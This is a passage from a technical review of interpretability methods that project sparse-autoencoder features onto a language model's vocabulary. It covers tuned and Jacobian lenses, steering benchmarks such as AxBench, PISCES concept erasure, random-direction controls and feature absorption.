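comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This requires training on text, and it rewards the lens for guessing the answer, not for showing what the model is currently computing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one question, the model had to identify Mars before giving its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" never came first.

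Their comparison also suggests that applying the tuned lens to decoder directions could hardly make the token lists of early SAE features more informative. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the bias, which would add the same token scores to every feature.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers of a Pythia model and combined this approach with the tuned lens. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer varied between tokens. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active in later layers.

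Features may be active at few layers because the model represents the same information along different directions in different layers. Lawson and colleagues therefore used the tuned lens to bring every layer's activations closer to the final layer's directions before passing them to the SAE. This didn't clearly make features active at more layers. The experiment measured when features are active, not which tokens they promote, so it doesn't show whether the tuned lens would improve token lists.

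### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens based on cause and effect. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones, and average the result over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

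The token scores for a decoder direction $d_i$ are then $W_U \, \text{LN}(J_\ell d_i)$. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary vocabulary projection. The calculation resembles the attributions that Templeton and colleagues used, but each of those applies to one text, while the Jacobian lens gives a single list of tokens for all texts. Unlike the ordinary projection, the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later tokens.

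Estimating the matrices takes the most compute. The standard procedure uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and runs one backward pass per text for every dimension of the residual stream. A stream with 4,096 dimensions needs about 4 million backward passes, although they can run in batches and the same passes cover every layer. Matrices estimated from only ten texts still outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding the intermediate steps of a computation. Once the matrices are estimated, each new projection needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

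Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to SAE decoder directions. They measured how sharply each feature's scores peak on a few tokens, using excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3). A feature for numeric limits scored 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens included "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím". The feature was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to write "limit", so these tokens reflected the feature's concept and more than just the model's next word.

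Most features did not have readable token lists. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop scored 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation scored 0.5. Their top tokens were unrelated to the texts that activated them. The share of features above the cut-off peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. This figure excludes features that mainly predict the next token, many of which would also have readable lists.

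This suggests that skipping the later layers is only part of the problem. Even when a lens includes them, many features don't correspond to any small set of words. The loop-variable feature presumably helps the model keep track of the code, a role that may not correspond to any word.

The Jacobian lens averages over many texts, so it can still miss effects that depend on the text, such as those of the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive a related bias towards directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A feature can matter a great deal in one kind of text without having such consistent effects.

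The lists also need more careful reading than those of the ordinary projection. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as an average over the model's expected future outputs. A word near the top may therefore be one the feature promotes immediately or one it makes more likely later. As with other fitted lenses, the top tokens depend partly on the texts used to estimate the matrix.

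Gurnee and colleagues found that the next MLP most strongly amplified the most readable features, those with the most sharply peaked scores, while the bottom half had about the same effect on it as random directions. This seems to conflict with Liu and Deng's finding that features with incoherent token lists had higher attention scores in Gemma, but the two groups studied different models, used different lenses and measured different components. Readable features may more often carry information for later layers to use, while unreadable ones may more often help determine where attention goes. Testing this would require taking both measurements on the same features.

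### Beyond single tokens

All these lists consist of single tokens. Barez and colleagues note that the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses share this limitation. A word such as "photoperiodism" may have no token of its own. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed the idea of blackmail only as "black".

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that end just before the word would appear. The word's direction is the average activation at the end of those passages, after some statistical correction. This lens could identify "blackmail" as a whole word, but it needs a few hundred runs of the model per word and a list of words chosen in advance. It also sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The reported tests use activations from running text, not SAE decoder directions.

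He and colleagues mention two further extensions of the logit lens. Pal and colleagues (2023) predict future tokens from a hidden state, which could help with features that affect the output several tokens later. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) generates an explanation in words, so the answer isn't limited to single tokens. *SAEVerbalizer* does something similar for SAE features, although it hardly works without fine-tuning. *Query Lens* also works on SAE features but outputs a list of tokens.

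## Does the projection help to steer a model or remove a concept?

Most features have no coherent token list, but a few good features are enough for some purposes. Someone who wants a model to write about hair, or to stop giving out information about guns, has to find a handful of suitable features among many thousands. Searching by token list takes little compute, and they can check their choice by seeing how the model behaves after they adjust those features.

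Researchers usually choose features for steering by reading the texts that activate them. Arad and colleagues argue that this often picks the wrong features, because a feature can detect a concept without making the model write about it. They propose two scores to distinguish these two roles, and both depend on the list of tokens from the feature's projection.

### The input score and the output score

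For each feature, let $L$ be the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. To compute the input score, Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token with the strongest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that are also on the list:

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

A feature that activates on "primary" and has "primary" on its list scores high. A feature that activates on "election" and promotes "year" scores zero, although it detects something in the text just as clearly. The input score therefore measures whether a feature promotes the same tokens it activates on, which is narrower than its name suggests.

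The output score comes from steering. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and the researchers raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature. They then take the listed token that the model ranks highest. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

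In practice, the rank hardly affects the output score. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token ranked 1,000th still has a factor of 0.99, so the score nearly equals the gain in probability. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor.

This does test the token list, since the later layers also run and could cancel the feature's direct effect. But the test is easy to pass, because only one of the 20 tokens has to become likely and the feature is activated very strongly. The direct effect on a token's odds grows exponentially with the feature's activation, so a token can dominate here even if the feature barely affects it in normal use.

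### Where the scores are high

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 2,600 and 4,200 features in total. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, this pattern reverses. Features in between tend to score low on both.

They take the high input scores in layers 0 and 1 as evidence that the projection works even there. But Gemma's tied embeddings could produce such scores even if the features had no effect on the output.

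Few features score high on both measures. In a scatter plot of the two scores, most lie close to one axis or the other. The exceptions have odd effects when used for steering. The list for one feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B consists almost entirely of forms of "contact", with " lenses" in 18th place. When the researchers steered with this feature, the model wrote about "lenses" over and over, apparently continuing as though the previous word had been "contact".

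A feature in layer 8 with a high input score and almost no output score shows the same behaviour more clearly. Its top five tokens are all forms of "primary". Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering produced "school school school". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 whose token list begins with forms of "hair" has an output score of 0.81. With a suitable steering strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess".

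### What the filter adds

To test whether the output score predicts useful steering, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 short openings, such as "She saw a", by up to 20 tokens. They counted the tokens in each continuation that were on the feature's list. For each feature, they chose the steering strength with the highest ratio of this count to perplexity, which rises when text becomes incoherent.

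Without a filter, each text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.01 raised the average by about 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding features at random made no significant difference.

Some of this gain comes from using later layers. Late features averaged about 0.8 before filtering, though the filter also raised them to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test is also partly circular, because the filter keeps features that promote their listed tokens and the measure of success counts those same tokens. The test does show that one quick check on one prompt predicts what happens over longer texts and other prompts. Checking whether the text is about the right concept requires a measure of success that doesn't use the token list.

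### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides such a measure. It uses 500 concepts, taken from Neuronpedia's feature labels, for each of four layers across the two Gemma-2 models. The model follows ordinary instructions while a method steers it towards a concept, and a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any zero makes the final score zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero.

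AxBench also measures how well each method detects a concept in a text. It uses AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
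| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a direction trained only to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features did badly. Asking the model to include the concept worked more than five times as well, and even the simple method of subtracting average activations did better. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

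In the two SAE rows, choosing the feature that best detects the concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe is among the best detectors, yet it steers worse than either SAE method. A direction that reliably indicates a concept can therefore be nearly useless for producing it.

### How much of the gap does the filter close?

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with high output scores. The rows for other methods are from Wu and colleagues.

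| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, which is true relative to the published AxBench scores. Relative to their unfiltered run, the filter improved steering by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the total gain came before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this earlier gain, and they also used another judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They put the layer 20 result at 90.7% of the best method's score, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA. The result is 87% of ReFT-r1's score.

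The comparison also favours the filtered features, because their average leaves out every concept whose feature failed the threshold, while the averages for prompting and ReFT-r1 include all 500 concepts. The comparison is fair if the user can pick any feature that steers well, but not if the user needs a particular concept.

Later work relies less on the output score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active mainly in posts with that tag. They applied a very low output-score threshold, kept the 50 best feature-label pairs for each site, and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B.

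At several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA, though usually less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from better labels, which were based on texts alone. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' view that activations are little help in identifying features that steer well. The two results may be compatible if the activation-based labels in AxBench were poor. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs and couldn't steer it well.

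Their examples show that the judge also makes errors. A feature for "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", and the judge gave the output zero for the concept even though hypertrophy means muscle growth, an obvious match.

The most recent direct test of the output-score filter found no benefit. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B under the AxBench rules. They averaged the steering score for each filter over different shares of retained features. Their own filter, in which a language model judges each feature from evidence about its inputs and outputs, scored 23% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than the output-score filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than keeping every feature.

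They point out that their result doesn't refute the earlier one, because their model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing the steering strength differed from those of Arad and colleagues. In the smaller model, a high output score was a less reliable sign of fluent text that followed the instructions. Even with the better filter, steering remains far behind prompting, which had scored 0.731 at that layer in AxBench, compared with an unfiltered steering average of 0.140.

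SAE steering can work better with many features at once. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) combined features whose activations differ between desired and undesired outputs, and added others with similar directions. With their best version, 85% of Llama-2-7B's outputs were non-toxic, compared with 63% without steering and 68% when steering with the difference between average activations. On Gemma-2-2B the advantage was smaller, and on one of three tasks it disappeared. Replacing half of the 100 top-ranked features with random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved the results, so rankings by activation are far from optimal.

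*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a more basic problem with statistical rankings. When features were selected for their large coefficients, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering. In four settings, the coefficient had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested. Attributions had the right sign for at least 379 of 380 pairs, even under strong steering. Measuring or estimating a feature's effect on the output is therefore worthwhile, even though the evidence for the output score in particular is mixed.

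### Finding the features for a concept

Removing a concept is a harder test of feature selection, because the method has to find enough features to stop the model from answering questions about the concept, while avoiding features the model needs for other topics. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) remove concepts with a method called PISCES, which, unlike steering, permanently changes the model's weights.

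PISCES finds features by vocabulary projection. For the concept "Culture of Greece", the steps were:

1. Take the Wikipedia article on the concept and find its most distinctive tokens. The researchers picked " Greek", " Greece" and " Athens" by hand from near the top of the ranking.
2. Add spelling variants and tokens with similar embeddings, such as "Athenian" and the German "Griechenland".
3. Project every SAE feature onto the vocabulary, and keep those with more than four of these tokens at the top or bottom of their lists.
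4. Check the remaining features by hand, which typically takes less than a minute. One feature passed because its list consisted of forms of "Greek" and "Greece". Another also promoted " Italians", " Egyptians" and " Americans", so the researchers rejected it.
5. Drop any feature whose removal noticeably lowers the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

The hand check deals with broader lists that would mislead an automatic match, but it also means the results don't measure what the projection achieves on its own.

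### Editing the weights

The edit relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a sum of its neurons' output vectors. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can therefore also split up each neuron's vector $v_k$. Let $m_{k,i}$ be the amount of feature $i$ in $v_k$, and $M_i$ the largest such amount in any neuron. PISCES edits only neurons in which

$$m_{k,i} \geq \tau M_i$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Editing every neuron would do more damage, because the SAE reconstructs each vector slightly wrongly and the errors add up.

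In the selected neurons, PISCES replaces $m_{k,i}$ with $-\mu M_i$ and rebuilds the vector from its features. Leaving aside the reconstruction error, the new vector is

$$v_k' = v_k - (m_{k,i} + \mu M_i)\, d_i$$

With $\mu = 0$, this would just delete the feature from the neuron. The researchers tried values from 4 to 50. At $\mu = 10$, the neuron that had contributed most to " Greek" pushes against it ten times as hard as it used to push for it. (The signs are reversed if the feature suppresses the concept, or if the neuron's activation is usually negative on text about it.)

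So PISCES suppresses a concept as well as removing it. After the edit, a model could fail to answer "Athens" because it no longer has the information, or because the edited neurons make the word very unlikely.

### How well the removal works

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the edited models 50 open questions about each concept and tested them on similar topics and general abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on text about the concept, filtered to exclude answers to the test questions. All figures are percentages of the original model's performance.

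| Model and method | Concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Following instructions | Concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |
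| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |

RMU and ELM fine-tune the model to unlearn a concept, while MEMIT edits individual facts. PISCES removes about as much of the concept as the best of these methods, and its differences from the closest method in the first column are well within the margin of error. In Gemma, its advantage is less damage to similar topics. In Llama, its main difference from RMU is that less of the concept comes back after fine-tuning.

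However, accuracy in Llama recovered from 7.7% to 65.4%. Since the researchers had filtered out the answers, most of this recovery presumably reflects information that was still in the model. Much of the original effect was therefore suppression of that information.

A later comparison is less favourable to PISCES. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tested eight of the concepts on open-ended questions, the type on which PISCES does best. In Gemma, the remaining accuracy was 6.5 with PISCES, 8.2 with RMU and 2.5 with a method called CRISP. In Llama, it was 5.3 with PISCES, 4.8 with RMU and 5.5 with CRISP.

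The best evidence for the token lists comes from comparing concepts. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues rated how closely each selected feature's list matched its concept, and after erasure the model was less accurate on concepts with better matches (a correlation of −0.72). Erasure worked well for golf, baseball and Ireland, which had clear features, but not for uranium, which didn't. With 11 concepts this is only suggestive, and some concepts may be easier to isolate. The rival methods don't use SAE features, so the main results can't show whether choosing features by their activating texts would have worked better. The researchers chose projection because of earlier results on output-based descriptions, where its advantage was smaller than they imply.

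With projection, the search takes little computation. It takes about the same amount for ten concepts as for one, because the token lists can be reused. For ten concepts in Gemma, PISCES needs roughly a fiftieth of the computation that RMU needs, not counting SAE training.

### What a working intervention proves

If forcing a feature to be active makes a model write about hair, the feature can promote that concept. The test doesn't tell us when the feature becomes active by itself, because the researcher sets its activation. The "hair" feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero, so it was never most active on a word from its list in the sampled sentences. It could be active just before "hair" is likely to appear, or only in certain kinds of description. Anyone who used it to find texts about hair might miss most of them, even if it steers well.

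Such mismatches are common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues examined 215 features of Gemma-2-2B for which they had reliable descriptions of both the input and the output. The input and output expressed the same concept for only 29% of the features. For 64%, the concepts were different but related, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes " Malibu", " Kauai" and " Puglia". For the other 7%, the evidence didn't establish a connection. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

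Successful removal is somewhat better evidence about how the model normally uses a feature, because the edited neurons act only when the model itself activates them. They must be active on many questions about the concept, or the edit would have no effect. But the strong negative push makes it hard to tell how much the model relied on the feature before the edit. An edit with $\mu = 0$ would test this more directly.

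Testing whether a feature activates whenever a concept is present requires texts labelled for that concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's tagged posts come close, and the features they matched to tags also steer well, so the same feature can both detect a concept and steer towards it. However, their matching score deliberately penalises false alarms more than misses. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. A feature can therefore be labelled "baseball" and steer towards baseball while staying inactive in many posts about it.

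## Could a readable token list be an artefact?

Steering can show that a feature promotes the tokens on its list, but researchers have tested only a small fraction of features this way. For the rest, the main evidence for a list is that its tokens look related. This can mislead, because related tokens already lie close together in the unembedding matrix, and because SAEs can find features that look interpretable even in an untrained model.

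### Lists from random directions

If a direction gives " ice" a high score, it usually gives " Ice" and " frozen" high scores too, because their vectors in $W_U$ are similar. The ten tokens on a list are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens consists of 1,000 clusters of 50, and any two tokens in a cluster have cosine similarity $c$. For a random direction, the score of token $v$ in cluster $k$ is, up to a common scale,

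$$s_v = \sqrt{c}\,Z_k + \sqrt{1-c}\,\varepsilon_v$$

where $Z_k$ and $\varepsilon_v$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The luckiest of the 1,000 clusters will have a $Z_k$ of about 3.2. If $c$ is 0.8, about five of the top ten tokens come from that cluster, which most readers would take for a concept. If $c$ is 0.5, only about two do.

Real vocabularies are less regular than this, so the rate of accidental lists has to come from measurement. One would project many random directions, score their lists in the same way as those of features, and compare. Let $p$ be the share of features with readable lists and $r$ the share of random directions with them. If features with no real connection to their tokens behave like random directions, the share with a real connection is

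$$\frac{p - r}{1 - r}$$

About 26% of features in Gemma-2-9B pass Liu and Deng's test for coherent token lists. If 5% of random directions also passed, about 22% of features would have a real connection. If 20% passed, the figure would be under 8%, and most of the readable lists would be accidents.

Liu and Deng compared readable features only with other features of the same SAE, so their ablations don't give a value for $r$.

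Geva and colleagues compared neurons' vectors with random ones. In their Wikipedia model, annotators found no semantic or grammatical patterns in the random vectors, so the matches there must have been names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, annotators marked 4% of the tokens from random vectors as semantic, against 24.9% of those from neurons. Chance could therefore explain about a sixth of the semantic matches, compared with more than two-fifths of all matches.

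These numbers are encouraging for the projection, but they come from only ten random vectors. With 30 tokens per vector, 4% is 12 of 300 tokens, which could all have come from one or two lists. The rate of real connections may also differ between SAE features and neurons.

The choice of random directions also matters. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of suppressing personal information with SAE features, points out that a uniformly random direction is almost perpendicular to the region where a model's activations lie. Adding it to the residual stream might disrupt predictions for that reason alone. The study therefore adds a second control, which replaces each feature's direction with those of 20 other live features and keeps the position and size of the intervention the same.

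Other features are a sensible control for an intervention, but we can't use them to measure how often token lists are readable by accident, because they may represent real concepts that make their lists readable. A random direction drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations would be a better control. It would favour the dimensions the model uses most, but it wouldn't be chosen to represent any particular concept.

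Random directions can also change a model's writing in ways that are easy to describe. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features behind a model's assistant persona, tried 50 random directions in each of three layers, and between 40% and 72% of them passed its filter, depending on the layer. Some gave the text a mood, such as "melancholic" or "soft", and others introduced arbitrary concepts such as "Burdens". None reproduced the assistant-inducing effects that some SAE features had. A vague description of a feature's effect on the output is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a specific effect that random directions never produce.

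A harder comparison would use directions from the unembedding matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to study how a model selects vocabulary without running the model on text. This method finds the directions that account for most of a matrix. An SAE feature near one of these directions would have a token list similar to that direction's, whatever the feature's role in the model.

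Some researchers now train SAEs to link features to tokens. *VASAE* (2026) pulls decoder directions towards reference directions for vocabulary tokens during training. This may make features easier to name, but because the training rewards readable token lists, such a list is no longer independent evidence about the model.

### Models that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues' shuffled one-layer model had features that were easy to label from their activations. Heap and colleagues looked for the same problem in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

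| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights apart from the embedding and unembedding matrices |
| Control | The input embeddings, drawn afresh each time a token occurs |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, based on texts that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which the feature was active. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models.

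A possible explanation is that a random network preserves structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sparse combination of different directions with the same $z$. An SAE could recover $z$ from either. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP can make its input look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

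The features differed more than their scores did. The random models' features mostly activated on a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "Fest". The trained model also had features that activated on many different tokens and were still easy to explain. Some of the explanations were also poor. For example, one feature of a re-randomised model activated on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation described nouns for people or entities with possession of or authority over something.

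Heap and colleagues claim that a high average interpretability score can't show that SAEs have learned anything from trained models. They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from them. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested a broader point than the current title, which is about the metrics.

The scores measure how well explanations predict activations, so they aren't direct evidence about token lists. In the fully re-randomised models, the lists should be meaningless, because a random unembedding matrix doesn't place related tokens close together.

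A model with random layers and trained, tied embeddings would be a more revealing test. In such a model, a feature that detects " small" could have " small", " smaller" and " tiny" at the top of its list just because it reads that token, even though the layers have learned nothing. Features in Gemma's early layers may get readable lists the same way. This shouldn't happen in Pythia, whose embeddings are untied, but much of the evidence on token lists comes from Gemma.

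### SAEs with random directions

Another way to test an SAE is to keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways. They fixed the decoder directions at random values, fixed the encoder directions at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from a random start. The rest of the SAE trained as usual. The table shows results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

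| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had GPT-4o mini explain 200 features from each SAE and use the explanations to predict which texts activate each feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

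Across the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAE was significantly better than the partly random ones at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30. Their claim that the partly random SAEs match the trained one is therefore too strong.

The editing test also has a high baseline score. It changes features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at making the change and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would get about 0.5. The SAE with a fixed random decoder scores close to that. At layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can't distinguish between them there.

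The version that comes closest to the trained SAE is also the least random. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so each can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,d_{start} + 0.6\,g$$

where $g$ is any perpendicular direction that training selects. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A component of 0.6 is 30 times as large, and could easily determine which tokens come first on the list. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of being within 0.8 of a given concept's direction. That is correct, but a feature doesn't need to be so close to a concept to promote its tokens.

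The SAE with a fixed random decoder is the right one for testing token lists. Its directions are not learned in training, so any readable lists would be accidental. The best-performing version used directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues scored reconstruction, activations and factual edits, but not token lists. Projecting this decoder onto the vocabulary would give the value of $r$ and take only one matrix multiplication.

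They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A feature with a convincing activation-based label can have a decoder direction that is pure noise, so the label is no reason to trust the feature's token list, though it is commonly used as one.

### When one feature takes over part of another

A token list can reflect a real effect and still mislead readers about what a feature covers. In larger SAEs, a general feature often splits into narrower ones. This splitting may be harmless, as when one SAE on Gemma-2-2B has separate features for words that start with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a more troublesome variant, feature absorption, in which the general feature remains but stops activating on some cases it should cover.

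The cause is the pressure to use few features. The word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both the word and its first letter will have a direction for each present on that word. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both features active, and their activations add up to 2. If the "short" feature points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector perfectly by itself with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off whenever "short" appears.

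Chanin and colleagues found this in a toy model with four features, then looked for it in real SAEs. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe to predict a word's first letter from the residual stream at the word itself. For each letter, they found the SAE feature whose encoder direction best matched the probe.

In layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It activated on most such words but not on " short", although the model could spell it. Feature 1085 activated on " short" instead, as it did on other variants of the word. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature. The model's knowledge of the first letter therefore came from a small part of the "short" feature.

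They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where a single feature takes over completely. They also apply it only up to layer 17 of 26, because after that attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

This affects token lists because the projection is linear if we leave out the normalisation. A decoder direction that combines two concepts therefore combines their logit weights in the same proportions. In the invented example below, "starts with S" adds 1 to the weight of every token that begins with S.

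| Token | "short" alone | Equal parts of both | 0.12 parts "starts with S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " short" | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.12 |
| " brief" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| " long" | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| " small" | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.32 |
| " seven" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.12 |

With equal parts, " small" moves up to second place and " seven" gets a substantial weight, so an attentive reader might notice the shared first letter. With 0.12 parts, the order doesn't change. The real case is more like the last column, since feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 was about five times as active on " short", so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. A token list leaves out the activation, so it would show variants of "short" but not this second role.

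The general feature's list is also misleading, because it would look complete. In the toy model, the feature's decoder direction still matches the general concept exactly, but its encoder doesn't respond to that concept when the specific one is also present. In early layers, projecting the encoder direction onto the input embeddings might reveal this gap by giving " short" an unexpectedly low score. Chanin and colleagues suggest that differences between encoder and decoder could help to detect absorption, although such differences can have other causes.

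Absorption is a particular problem when using token lists to find all the features for a concept. A search for lists of S-words would miss feature 1085, so removing every feature it found would still leave the model able to identify the first letter of "short".

### Do different SAEs find the same features?

Absorption depends on which features an SAE learns, and these vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

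The token list of a feature found in only one SAE still correctly describes how that feature's direction relates to the unembedding matrix, and ablation can confirm that the direction affects those tokens. But another SAE might divide the same activity differently, so a readable list doesn't show that the direction is a unit in the model's computation. If the list recurs in another SAE, that is some evidence that it isn't an accident, provided the two features also activate on the same texts. This condition is needed because large, tight clusters of tokens would recur even in lists from random directions.

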